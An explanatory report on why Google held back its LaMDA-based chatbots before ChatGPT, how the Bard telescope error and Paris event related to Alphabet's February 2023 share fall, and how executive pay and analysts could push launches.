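# Stock-market pressure and Google's AI launches after ChatGPT

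## Why had Google not released a chatbot before ChatGPT?

Google runs the world's most widely used search engine. Its parent company, Alphabet, trades on the stock market, and Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both. When OpenAI, a San Francisco startup backed by Microsoft, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had chatbots of its own but had kept them from the public. Within four months, Google had loosened the internal checks that an AI product had to pass before public release, announced a rival chatbot named Bard, seen Alphabet's shares lose about $100 billion in value in a day, and opened Bard to the public anyway. The episode raises the question of whether a share price can push a company into releasing AI systems that it had judged unready.

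The main dates:

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which gains more than a million users in five days.
- December 2022: Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, defend the company's caution at a staff meeting. Google's management also begins an emergency response to ChatGPT, reportedly under the name "code red".
- January 2023: Microsoft and OpenAI extend their partnership. Google lays off 12,000 people.
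- 6 February 2023: Google announces Bard and says that it is testing it.
- 7 February 2023: Microsoft presents a version of its search engine, Bing, with OpenAI's technology inside.
- 8 February 2023: Google shows Bard at an event in Paris, and Alphabet's shares fall.
- 21 March 2023: Google opens Bard to the public. It later renames the chatbot Gemini.

### Search advertising and language models

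Alphabet took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, most of it from search advertising, according to a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report that Fox Business republished as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Advertisers pay for places on the search results page, so the business depends on having room for ads there and on users trusting what they find. Google's hold on search looked firm in late 2022. A CNBC report republished by Newsio cited industry estimates that Google had at least 90% of the market, although its search revenue had grown only 4% from a year earlier.

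A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which engineers train on an enormous quantity of text. In basic training, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every "token", a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the word that came next in the original text. To write, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. ChatGPT and Google's chatbots all use the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

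That exercise does not check whether a sentence is true, and a false sentence can fit the patterns of the training text as well as a true one. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Google's main conversational model, gives an example from a chat about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. The model added that she had helped to inspire the painter Miró, but Miró worked from 1918 to the late 1960s, and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. The claim resembles what people write about artists, and the training rewarded only that kind of resemblance. Facts that change over time, such as a tennis player's age, cause further errors. Offensive output has the same cause, since the training text contains abuse and prejudice, and a model that continues such text well will sometimes continue the abuse.

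### Meena, LaMDA and the releases that Google refused

Around 2018, Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, started a chatbot as a side project, first called Meena. Google introduced it publicly in January 2020 in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, a paper by Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020). Adiwardana is another of De Freitas's surnames. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation.

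The team scored Meena by asking paid raters whether each reply made sense in context and whether it was specific to the conversation. "I don't know" makes sense almost anywhere, so it fails the second test. Averaging the two percentages gave Meena 79%, against 86% for people and about 56% for the best of the other chatbots tested. Across versions of Meena, 93% of the variation in the score was accounted for by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 before the team added a filter, which means it was roughly as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Versions that predicted text better also conversed better, and it was fairly clear that a larger model and more text would improve prediction. The team told raters to use common sense and to count a reply that seemed factually wrong as not making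 sense, but neither question covered whether a reply was harmful.

The team wanted outsiders to try Meena, even if only through a limited release like that of OpenAI's GPT-2, which went to researchers first. Google's leadership refused. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, told the Journal that leadership cited the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020), the blog post that introduced Meena, gave a similar explanation. It named safety and bias as the challenges and stated that "we are not currently releasing an external research demo", but left open whether Google would share the model itself in the following months. De Freitas, credited there as Adiwardana, signed the post while fighting the refusal internally, which is a reason to read it as the company's position rather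 than his own.

Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, then joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena, and was trained on 1.56 trillion words. People who heard De Freitas and Shazeer's requests told the Journal that the pair kept asking for wider access, first for outside researchers, then through Google Assistant, the voice helper that more than 500 million people used each month, and later in a public demo. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives did not allow a public demo, and in at least one instance they again cited safety and fairness. Instead, at Google's annual conference in May 2021, Pichai played a recording of two prepared conversations in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane.

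Both men left late that year. Pichai had personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but had not promised to release it. In November 2021 they incorporated Character Technologies, whose service lets people create chatbots that play famous or invented figures. Shazeer later said that "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

Google's own researchers found that LaMDA remained far below crowdworkers' performance on both safety and factual grounding, even after extra training. Thoppilan and colleagues drew up safety objectives from Google's AI Principles and collected 8,000 conversations, including some in which crowdworkers deliberately tried to make the model break those objectives. Other workers labelled the replies, and the team trained LaMDA to predict the labels. In use, the model drafted several candidate replies, discarded any whose predicted safety fell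 below a threshold, and sent the best of the rest. The team also trained it to consult a search system, a calculator and a translator to check facts before answering. With these changes, 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the world were traceable to a known source, though an untraceable claim may still be true. The extra training also improved safety considerably, whereas making the model larger had done little.

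Google then gave the public limited access to LaMDA through AI Test Kitchen, an app it presented at its May 2022 conference. From 25 August it admitted small groups of American users who had asked for access, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). In the app's three demos, users could name a place to imagine, have LaMDA break a goal into subtasks, or talk with it only about dogs. When the app reached Australia in October, Chung (2022) wrote in *Aussies, join us in the AI Test Kitchen* that expert testers attacking the model had found additional "harmful, yet subtle, outputs", including stereotypes about gender and culture, and that Google's protections had reduced the risk but not eliminated it.

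Google may have had bolder plans, but the evidence for them is the word of Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer. He told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at the May 2022 conference. He also said Google had planned to release it fully by the end of that year, according to a January 2023 Washington Post report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*.

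### The reasons for caution

Google adopted its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to identify targets in drone footage. Pichai set out seven objectives for the company's AI, which included avoiding "creating or reinforcing unfair bias" and building and testing systems for safety. The general rule was to proceed where "the overall likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides", taking social and economic factors into account. Decisions therefore depended on judgment rather than a fixed standard. One listed consideration was whether the technology was unique or already generally available, so the same chatbot could fail the test in 2021 and pass it in 2023 only because a rival had released something similar.

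Other companies had already been embarrassed by their AI releases. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay and withdrew it in less than a day, after users led it to praise Hitler and call for a race war. Some Google employees had Tay in mind while De Freitas was building Meena. Two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Facebook's owner, Meta, took down its scientific writing tool Galactica after three days of criticism. The Post reported that some of the frustration with the safety process inside Google came from a sense that management never released products because it feared bad publicity, for instance if a model showed bias. Google's AI Principles also forbid bias, so if Google cited bias when refusing to release a product, it could have been concerned about the people affected, the headlines, or both.

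Two public disputes made the subject more sensitive. Timnit Gebru, who had helped to lead Google's Ethical AI team, said in late 2020 that Google had fired her for refusing to retract a paper on the risks of large language models and then complaining about it to colleagues. Google denied that it had fired her and called the research insufficiently rigorous. In June 2022 Lemoine said publicly that LaMDA could think and feel like a child of seven to nine. Google put him on leave and in July dismissed him for violating security policies, as Fortune (2022) reported, and Pichai brushed the idea aside. Lemoine said that internal controversy over his conclusions had already ended the plan for a release that May. Both disputes brought Google unwelcome attention, but they do not easily support the explanation that it held back purely for safety. Gebru's paper was an argument for caution, and by her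 account management wanted it withdrawn. Lemoine's claim had little to do with whether LaMDA would insult or mislead anyone.

A chatbot also conflicts with search advertising, because a single direct answer replaces the page of links on which Google sells space. A direct answer may also leave Google liable if it is harmful or plagiarised, whereas a list of links only points to what other people have written. Employees gave the Post both reasons. O'Brien (2023) pointed out for the Associated Press, in *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, that Microsoft sells office software, which a language model can improve, while the gain to a company that depends on search advertising was less clear. The Journal's sources said that executives worried about both reputation and the advertising business. However, neither newspaper describes a particular release that Google turned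 down to protect advertising.

Poor quality was another reason, which Google's leaders have stressed more in hindsight. In an April 2026 podcast interview reported by PPC Land, Pichai said that the internal version of LaMDA he had seen was "a lot more toxic" and that Google had "a higher bar, maybe" for acceptable products. Google co-founder Sergey Brin has been more critical of the company. In *Google Origins and AI Futures* (Brin, 2025), he told a Stanford audience that Google had underinvested in the technology, had not taken it seriously enough, and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". Both men were looking back over several years, but Brin's account deserves somewhat more weight because he was admitting fault, while Pichai had an interest in presenting Google's lost lead as a choice.

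### What Pichai and Dean told staff in December 2022

At a company-wide meeting in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared, one of the most popular questions from employees was whether Google had missed an opportunity, given that it had had LaMDA for a while. According to CNBC's report on Newsio, Pichai and Dean replied that Google had similar capabilities but that a mistake would hurt it more, because people have to trust the answers they get from Google. Dean said that the company had much more "reputational risk" than a small startup, so it was moving "more conservatively". He said that models make things up and, when unsure, might answer that elephants lay the largest eggs. He put factual accuracy first for anything like search and named bias, toxicity and safety as concerns for other uses.

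Neither Dean nor Pichai defended keeping the models internal permanently. Dean said that Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products", and Pichai said that it had "a lot" planned for 2023 and needed to be "bold and responsible".

"Reputational risk" means a risk to Google. But the reputation in question was for reliable answers, and a bad answer usually harms the user before it harms the company, so protecting Google's reputation usually protects users too. There are exceptions. A company that cared only about its reputation would neglect harms that nobody traces back to the chatbot, and would worry about harmless but bizarre replies because they can draw a week of press coverage. In public that month, Google described the risks more broadly. Curry (2022), in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*, reported that James Manyika, Google's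 senior vice president for technology and society, spoke at a conference of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges".

### Did Google hold the chatbots back on safety grounds?

The claim holds up well as a description of what Google said before it had a rival to answer. In the Meena post, almost three years before ChatGPT, Google gave safety and bias as the obstacle to release. Nemade, who was on the team that wanted the release, reports that Google refused for the same reason. About four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that it would be irresponsible for Google to lead the way in letting people "produce stuff en masse without any controls". These statements could not have been made up afterwards to excuse a lost lead. The safety concerns in them were offensive, biased or false text and deliberate misuse,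 not the loss of human control over AI that "safety" often suggests in later debates.

The claim is weaker as a complete explanation, and Google itself does not quite make it. A spokesman told the Journal that the chatbot had gone through many reviews, which had barred wider release "for various reasons over the years". Google's refusal in 2020 to allow a small demo of Meena for researchers is probably the most informative case. The demo would have taken no advertising from search and reached few members of the public, so worry about lost revenue explains the refusal badly. The refusal fits rather well with worry about what the researchers might get Meena to say and then publish, and with a strict reading of the AI Principles.

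Gebru told the Post that Google was slow because it lacked a business incentive strong enough to justify risking its reputation. She said the people warning of harm had never had much power: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting." With ChatGPT on the market, she said, Google might see a threat to its core business and decide to take the risk. Responding to similar criticism, a Google spokesman told the Journal that there is a big gap between a research prototype and a product that is safe for daily use, and that a company of Google's size has to be more thoughtful than a startup.

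Gebru's account could be right even if LaMDA's faults were real. The disagreement is over whether Google was waiting for its engineers to reduce those faults to an acceptable level, or until it had enough to gain from releasing the chatbot despite them. Gebru had left Google on bad terms two years before ChatGPT, so she was inferring the motives for its later decisions without inside knowledge. The timing still supports her account. LaMDA did improve over the years, as Google says, but Thoppilan and colleagues compared it with human performance without naming a score at which it would be fit for release, and executives were still acknowledging in early 2023 that such models invent answers. Google explained the change by saying that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products and that, with so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it wasn't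 perfect.

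## Why did Alphabet's shares fall after the Bard demo?

Alphabet's shares closed 7.7% lower on 8 February 2023, two days after Google announced Bard, and lost another 4.4% the next day. AI Incident Database's *Incident 467* lists 14 press reports on Bard's wrong answer about a space telescope, and nine of the headlines link the fall in the shares to it. But investors had other reasons to sell on the morning of 8 February. Google had just given a presentation with little new in it, and Microsoft had shown a chatbot inside its search engine the day before. The cause matters because a loss due to the wrong answer would have been a reason for Google to check its work, while a loss due to Microsoft's lead would have been a reason to hurry.

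### From the announcement to the second day of losses

Pichai had raised expectations the week before. When Alphabet published its quarterly results on 2 February, he said he was excited by "the AI-driven leaps we're about to unveil in Search and beyond" (Alphabet, 2023). The results fell short of analysts' estimates, and the shares dropped 2.8% the next day.

On Monday 6 February, Pichai announced Bard in a blog post titled *An important next step on our AI journey*. Google would open it first to a group of outsiders it called trusted testers, and then to the public "in the coming weeks". This version of Bard used a much smaller model from the LaMDA family, which needed less computing power, so it could serve more people. He also promised that AI features would reach Google's search results "soon", without naming a date. Both the post and a Twitter advertisement suggested using Bard to explain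 the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries to a nine-year-old.

On Tuesday, Microsoft presented versions of Bing and the Edge browser built on OpenAI's technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that the "race starts today" in search, VentureBeat reported. Alphabet's shares still rose nearly 5% that day. Forbes' *Alphabet Stock Plunge Erases $100 Billion* (2023) linked the rise to the Bard announcement.

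On Wednesday, before the American stock market opened at 9:30 a.m. New York time, news broke that Reuters had discovered that Bard's answer in the telescope advertisement was wrong. The Reuters report, republished as Inquirer's *Google stocks drop after AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in promo* (2023), dates the discovery to just before Google's presentation that day, while Al Jazeera's *Google shares tank 8% as AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023) puts it some hours earlier.

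The presentation began in Paris at 2:30 p.m., or 8:30 a.m. in New York. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible for search, stood in for Pichai. Executives showed how Bard could set out the pros and cons of an electric car or plan a trip in northern California, and presented improvements to Maps, translation and phone-camera search. VentureBeat found that what they said about Bard mostly repeated Monday's post. A phone seemed to go missing during one demonstration, and the broadcast ended abruptly. Google had pulled the stream by 9:24 a.m., the time printed on Wccftech's *Google’s AI Bard Stumbles in a Live Event* (2023).

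CNBC's *Alphabet shares fall 7% following Google's A.I. event* (2023) reported that the shares slid during the event, presumably in premarket trading. They stood at $98.40 at 11:26 a.m., according to a Bloomberg report republished by Gulf Business. They closed at $99.37, with nearly three times the usual number of shares traded.

The selling continued on Thursday. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s $100 Billion Stock Swoon Shows AI Stakes Are Rising* (2023) reported a further fall of up to 5.1%, which put the shares on course for their worst two days since March 2020. The shares closed at $95.01. The wider market explains little of this. *US STOCKS-Wall St dips as Alphabet extends fall; Disney hits 5-month high* (Cherian and Biswas, 2023) reported that the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, was down only 0.24% by early afternoon.

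### The telescope error

In the advertisement, a short animation, a user asked Bard which new discoveries from the James Webb telescope to tell a nine-year-old about. One of Bard's answers said the telescope took the "very first pictures" of any planet beyond the solar system. But the Very Large Telescope, a European observatory in Chile, took the first such picture in 2004, and astronomers confirmed in 2005 that the object was a planet. Bove (2023), in *A robot's $100 billion error*, pointed out that this was long before the James Webb telescope launched in 2021.

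We can only infer how Bard came to write the sentence. In September 2022 NASA had announced the James Webb telescope's first direct image of an exoplanet (a planet outside the solar system). "Webb's first picture of an exoplanet" and "the first picture of an exoplanet, taken by Webb" use nearly the same words, so a model trained to predict likely text can easily confuse them. Bard also drew on web pages, so it may well have had a correct page and lost the qualification while simplifying the text for a child. People make the same kind of mistake. In *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, Gordon (2023) corrected Bard by writing that the Very Large Telescope discovered the first exoplanet in 2004, although astronomers had found exoplanets by indirect methods in the 1990s.

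Google's researchers had reason to expect such mistakes, since they had found them in the full-sized LaMDA and Bard ran on a smaller model.

The error appeared in an advertisement that Google had posted two days earlier, although many reports called it a demo error, which suggests that Bard failed live on stage. Google had as much time as it wanted to check the advertisement, and anyone who worked on language models knew that they invent facts. The error is therefore better evidence of how carefully Google checked its publicity than of how well Bard worked. A Google spokesperson replied that the mistake highlighted the importance of "a rigorous testing process", which the company was starting that week with its trusted testers, so the advertisement went out before outside testing had begun.

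### How much value did Alphabet lose?

Alphabet's shares fell as much as 9% during the day on 8 February and closed down 7.68%, according to Zee Business' *How Bard’s goof up cost Google over $100 billion in market value* (2023). *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (Olson, 2023), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, gives the 9% figure.

The dollar figure follows from the share price and the number of shares. Al Jazeera reported at one point on Wednesday that the shares were down $8.59 to $99.05, so Tuesday's close was $107.64. MarketBeat gives Wednesday's close of $99.37, which is $8.27 lower. In its annual report, Alphabet counted 5,956 million Class A shares, 883 million Class B shares and 5,968 million Class C shares in late January, or 12,807 million together. Hence:

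$8.27 × 12,807 million ≈ $106 billion

The $106 billion is the drop in Alphabet's market value, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. This calculation uses the Class A price for every share, but Class C shares trade at a slightly different price and Class B shares do not trade, so the true figure could differ by a billion or two. The company lost no cash, and shareholders who kept their shares regained the lost value when the price recovered.

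| Date | Closing price | Change on the day | Market value lost since 7 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | $107.64 | nearly +5% | |
| 8 February | $99.37 | −7.7% | $106 billion |
| 9 February | $95.01 | −4.4% | $162 billion |
| 10 February | $94.57 | −0.5% | $167 billion |

The two-day loss matches the $160 billion reported in KSL's *How much money did Google lose after new Bard AI chatbot error?*. Bloomberg's figure of about $170 billion comes from Thursday's trading, before the shares recovered slightly.

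Alphabet's shares had jumped on Tuesday, so Wednesday's close was only about 3% below Monday's. Much of the $100 billion loss was value that investors had added the day before.

The fall was also small next to the previous year's losses. Alphabet's shares fell by close to 40% in 2022 (Bowman, 2023, in *ii view*). On 3 February 2023, the company was worth $1.36 trillion, after gaining 18.8% since New Year (University of Maryland, *2023 YTD percentage Returns of 5 Largest U.S. Stocks (Saturday, February 4)*, 2023). Ignoring share buybacks, these figures imply a loss of roughly $760 billion in 2022, about seven times the loss on 8 February. Reuters put the 2023 gain before the fall at 15%. That looks too low, because the shares were already up 18.8% on 3 February and were higher still four days later; about 20% is nearer. Even after Thursday's losses, the shares were worth more than at the start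 of the year.

Alphabet's shares took about two months to recover. The next table adds figures from the Maryland blog's lists of 18 February, 25 February and 1 April.

| Gain since the start of 2023, as of | Alphabet | Microsoft | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | 18.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 17 February | 6.9% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| 24 February | 1.0% | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| 31 March | 17.6% | 20.2% | 7.0% |

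Alphabet's shares closed at $108.37 on 6 April, above their level before the fall, according to Options Analysis Suite's *GOOGL Options History* (2023). They slipped back the next trading day and ended the month at $107.05. Also on 6 April, Pichai told The Wall Street Journal that people would "absolutely" be able to converse with a language model inside Google's search engine, according to Fortune (2023). The Paris presentation had lacked that commitment, but one day's price is weak evidence that investors had been waiting for it.

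### An event study of 8 February

Part of any day's price change has nothing to do with the company. If bad economic news pushes down the whole market, Alphabet falls too. An event study is the standard way to remove that part. The researcher picks the day on which some news arrived, estimates what the share would have done without the news, and subtracts this from what it did. The remainder is the abnormal return:

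abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

β, or beta, measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. A share with a beta of 1.15 tends to move 1.15% when the market moves 1%. α is the share's average daily return on days when the market doesn't move. Researchers normally estimate both numbers from several months of daily prices before the event. α is close to zero over a single day, so the calculation below leaves it out.

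For beta it uses the 1.15 in a student report on Alphabet from the University of Iowa (2023). The S&P 500 lost 1.11% on 8 February, according to a Reuters market report republished as Lincoln Daily News' *Wall St falls after recent strong gains, Alphabet shares sink*, which mentioned investors' concern about interest rates. The steps are:

- Expected return: 1.15 × (−1.11%) = −1.28%
- Abnormal return: −7.68% − (−1.28%) = −6.40%
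- In dollars: 6.40% of $1,379 billion (the market value on 7 February) ≈ $88 billion

The market's fall that day therefore accounts for about $18 billion of the $106 billion loss. The choice of beta makes little difference, since any value between 1 and 1.3 gives an abnormal return between −6.2% and −6.6%. The choice of index matters slightly more. Alphabet is a large member of the S&P 500, so its own fall pulled the index down, and the calculation slightly understates the part of the loss specific to the company. An index of communication companies would understate it much more, since that index fell 4.1% that day largely because Alphabet is one of its biggest members.

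At 6.4%, the abnormal return was about 2.7 times Alphabet's typical daily move. Options Analysis Suite puts Alphabet's annualized volatility, measured over 60 trading days, at an average of 37.6% in April 2023. Dividing by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives a typical daily move of about 2.4%. Those 60 days include the crash itself, which inflates this figure. A proper study would use the months before the event, but random fluctuation is an unlikely explanation with either period.

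The method shows that something specific to Alphabet cost its shareholders around $88 billion that day, but it can identify the cause only if there was a single piece of relevant news. Reuters' discovery of the error and the Paris presentation came within hours of each other on 8 February, and Microsoft had held its event the day before. Minute-by-minute prices would be of limited help because both the discovery and the presentation came before the market opened. Forbes wrote that the fall "worsened" after Reuters reported the error, which suggests the shares were already dropping, but it gave no prices to show by how much.

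### What were investors reacting to?

Some people in the market blamed the wrong answer. "This is a hiccup here and they're severely punishing the stock for it," said Dennis Dick of Triple D Trading, quoted by Al Jazeera. He thought the fall was justified because investors were so keen to see how Google would counter Microsoft. The error cost Google nothing directly, so it could only have mattered as a sign of something else. That a company as cautious as Google had failed to check its own advertisement was more surprising than any sign that Bard was unreliable. Unreliability is serious for a company whose users expect correct answers, but ChatGPT was already well known for making things up, and few investors can have believed that Google's chatbot never did.

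The presentation better explains at least part of the fall. A share price reflects what investors expect, so an event can lower it by offering less than they hoped. Pichai had promised leaps in search, and Alphabet's market value had risen by about $60 billion on Tuesday, the day after the Bard announcement. Then the executives in Paris gave no details of how or when Bard would become part of Google's search engine. Analysts at the investment bank Evercore, quoted by CNBC, saw "little incremental news" in the event and thought that Google had shown its AI in a "perhaps rushed" way. This disappointment could easily have undone Tuesday's gain, but it explains less well why the shares kept falling on Thursday, to well below Monday's price.

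Alphabet's shares probably fell because investors worried that Microsoft threatened Google's business. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities said "This sell off is ChatGPT driven" in an earlier version of the Reuters report, carried by BusinessLIVE, and added that investors saw Bard as far behind. King Lip of Baker Avenue Wealth Management, which owned shares in both companies, told Reuters that people were starting to ask whether Microsoft would become a formidable competitor in Google's main business. Bloomberg's reporters, in an article republished by Time, compared the 7.7% fall with the 2.8% fall after the disappointing results and concluded that success in AI had become very important to investors.

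Yet hardly any analysts expected Google to lose the search market. Lip himself called Bing "a far, far cry away from Google's search capabilities". Brent Thill of the investment bank Jefferies wrote that Microsoft would "need a crowbar to pry away advertisers from Google". Evercore's analysts rated Google's technology "at least as good" as its rivals'. Analysts at Bank of America thought the company was well prepared, although they listed inaccuracy, bias and misuse among the risks.

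These views are compatible with a large fall in the share price, because even a small chance of losing a very large business can lower a company's value substantially. Suppose that in the worst case AI search would cost Alphabet half its value. Investors who raised their estimate of that probability from 5% to 18% could still think it improbable, but they should pay about 6.5% less for the shares, which is roughly the size of the abnormal return on 8 February.

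Alphabet's shares rose on Tuesday, the day Microsoft presented, which is hard to explain if investors feared Bing. They may have expected Google to match Microsoft on Wednesday and become worried only when it did not. If so, Google's weak presentation mattered because Microsoft's had been strong, and it makes little sense to divide the $88 billion loss between them.

### The errors in Microsoft's demonstration

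Microsoft's event offers a rough test of how much a factual error costs, because its demonstration contained several. Dmitri Brereton, an independent AI researcher, went through the answers and published the results in dkb.blog's *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023). The worst came when Microsoft asked Bing to summarise a financial report from the clothing company Gap:

- Bing gave an operating margin, the share of sales left after running costs, of 5.9%. That number appears nowhere in the report. The correct figure was 4.6%, or 3.9% after the adjustment that Bing said it had made.
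- It gave adjusted earnings of $0.42 a share, when the report had $0.71.
- It said that Gap expected sales to grow by a low double-digit percentage. Gap expected them to shrink by a mid-single-digit one.

Bing then compared these figures with equally unreliable ones for another clothing company, Lululemon. It also criticised a pet vacuum cleaner for its short cord, citing an article about a cordless model. Microsoft had recorded the searches the day before, according to OnMSFT's *Bing Chat demo was filled with mistakes of its own, says report*, so it could not blame the errors on the pressure of a live performance.

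Brereton thought these mistakes were worse than Bard's, which seems right, since a reader who relied on the Gap summary could have lost money, while the telescope answer would have misinformed a child about astronomy. But the press took about a week to notice them. Meanwhile, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Rejoins Apple in $2 Trillion Club as Rally Accelerates* (2023) reported that Microsoft's shares had risen as much as 3.4% early on 8 February, while Alphabet's were falling. Microsoft's shares gave up some of that gain later in the day. When the errors came out, a Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune that the company expected mistakes "during this preview period" and wanted feedback to help it improve.

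Microsoft's shares also fell. The company was worth more than $2 trillion at its high on 8 February and $1.93 trillion on 17 February, two days after Fortune covered the errors. The loss of over $70 billion was fairly close to Alphabet's $88 billion, but it was spread over more than a week and measured from a momentary peak, and the whole market slipped in the same period. By then people were also sharing Bing's argumentative and "unhinged" replies, so the factual errors were not Microsoft's only embarrassment. Over the two weeks from 3 February, Microsoft's shares ended almost exactly where they had started, while Alphabet's lost about 10%.

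The comparison with Microsoft is evidence against the idea that investors punish a chatbot's factual errors in themselves. It is weaker evidence about whether Bard's error hurt Alphabet's shares. Alphabet depended on search far more than Microsoft did, so the same wrong answer could reasonably have hurt its shares more.

Microsoft's shares were flat, which also makes it less clear that Alphabet's fell because investors thought Microsoft was ahead. If investors had simply expected Google's future profits to go to Microsoft, Microsoft's market value should have risen by as much as Alphabet's fell. Some of that gain may have come earlier, since Microsoft's shares had already risen 29% from their November low. Or investors may have feared that chatbots would make search less profitable for everyone, in which case Google could lose a lot without Microsoft gaining much.

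### More careful or faster?

A manager at Google could have concluded from the fall either that the company had moved too slowly or that it had rushed. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, made both criticisms in one statement to Reuters. He said Google seemed "to have fallen asleep on implementing this technology into their search product", and that its scramble to catch up had led to a rushed announcement and an embarrassing mistake. Some Google employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched" on an internal message board and criticised Pichai in particular, CNBC found, as reported in gHacks' *Google employees criticize Bard's botched announcement*. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said the following Monday that Google had hesitated to release a rival to ChatGPT because such systems produce wrong and sometimes toxic statements.

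The price movements aren't conclusive, but they gave an executive who wanted Alphabet's share price to recover more reason to launch something than to wait. Investors had bid the shares up on Tuesday, after Google announced a chatbot that outsiders had not yet tested. They sold when Google had no date for putting it into search. Microsoft made worse mistakes with a product people could already use, but its shares did not crash comparably.

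The two lessons conflict less than they seem to. Checking one sentence about a telescope would have taken a few minutes and would not have delayed the launch. Making Bard safe for public use might have required months of testing, but the February share fall was almost no guide to whether that testing was needed, because investors had not yet seen how Bard behaved in ordinary use. Google had promised to open Bard to the public in "the coming weeks" and did so on 21 March, six weeks after the Paris presentation.

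## How can a share price push managers to launch early?

The fall in Alphabet's shares in February 2023 did not reduce the company's cash, because investors mostly trade shares with one another. Alphabet also did not need to sell more shares to raise money. It ended 2022 with $114 billion in cash and marketable securities, after spending $59 billion that year on share buybacks, according to its earnings-call transcript (Alphabet, 2023). A low share price could therefore affect the release of a chatbot only by influencing executives and staff who own shares, analysts who question the executives, investors who demand changes, or directors who can dismiss the chief executive.

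### Pay in shares

On 19 December 2022, less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release, a committee of Alphabet's board granted Pichai a share award with a target value of $210 million. His salary was $2 million. The date probably had nothing to do with ChatGPT, because the committee made these awards every three years and had made the last one in December 2019. In the filing that disclosed the award, Alphabet (2022) described two parts:

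- $84 million in shares that Pichai would receive in twelve quarterly instalments from 25 March 2023, as long as he stayed in the job.
- $126 million in performance shares. The number he received would depend on how Alphabet's total shareholder return (the change in the share price plus any dividends) ranked against the S&P 100, an index of very large American companies. Half of these shares depended on the return over 2023 and 2024, and half on the return from 2023 to 2025.

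The committee had raised the performance part from 43% of the award to 60%. It set the target at 1,338,859 shares, based on the average November 2022 share price of $94.11. Alphabet's *Notice of 2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2023) states that Pichai would receive half the target number if Alphabet ranked at the 25th percentile, all of it at the 55th, double at the 75th or above, and none below the 25th. At November's price, the performance shares could be worth up to $252 million. Between the 55th and 75th percentiles, overtaking one more company would earn him about 67,000 more shares, or $6.3 million.

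The award gave Pichai a strong reason to care about the share price, but mostly about the price at the end of 2024 and 2025. A chatbot that impressed investors in February 2023 and disappointed them a year later would have earned him little. His previous award shows how slowly this kind of pay responds to the share price. In January 2023, despite the slump of 2022, he received 193% of the target number of shares for the second half of that award, because the return over the full three years was 47.5%. The quarterly instalments depend more on short-run prices. The first arrived four days after Google opened Bard to the public, but it was only about 74,000 shares, so a 10% higher price would have added roughly $0.7 million.

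The committee argued that its pay plans discourage "short-term risk taking at the expense of long-term results". That seems right for faults that appear within two or three years, but the plans do much less to prevent harm that takes longer to appear or falls on people who own no Alphabet shares. Boardroom Alpha reported that Pichai's 2026 award again contained two sets of performance shares worth $63 million each, so the committee evidently remained satisfied with the design.

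The share price affected other employees sooner. Alphabet pays its staff partly in shares, which they receive over several years. An award of shares worth $100,000 at the average price of December 2021 would have been worth about $65,000 in November 2022. By the same calculation, an award to Raghavan, the head of search, fell from a target value of $35 million to under $23 million. If the price stays low, a company can either grant more shares, which dilutes the other shareholders, or risk losing staff to rivals. De Freitas and Shazeer had already left Google, but over its refusal to launch, not over pay. No public evidence connects staff pay to the decision to release Bard.

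### Analysts and the February earnings call

Analysts at investment banks forecast companies' profits and advise clients on which shares to buy. They have no authority over a company, but its executives answer their questions in public four times a year. On 12 December 2022, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley published a note on whether ChatGPT threatened Google. He wrote that, in the worst case, language models could "disrupt Google's position as the entry point for people on the Internet", according to the CNBC report on Newsio. He remained confident in Google, partly because it was building similar models and he expected more products from it "over time". Such confidence puts some pressure on a company, because an analyst who expects products may change his mind if none appear.

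Pichai made his promise in his opening statement on the call of 2 February 2023, before any analyst asked a question. He said Google would make its language models available "in the coming weeks and months", starting with LaMDA, and that people would "very soon" be able to use its newest models "as a companion to Search". He also said Google had been preparing for this moment since early 2022, which would mean it began well before ChatGPT was released.

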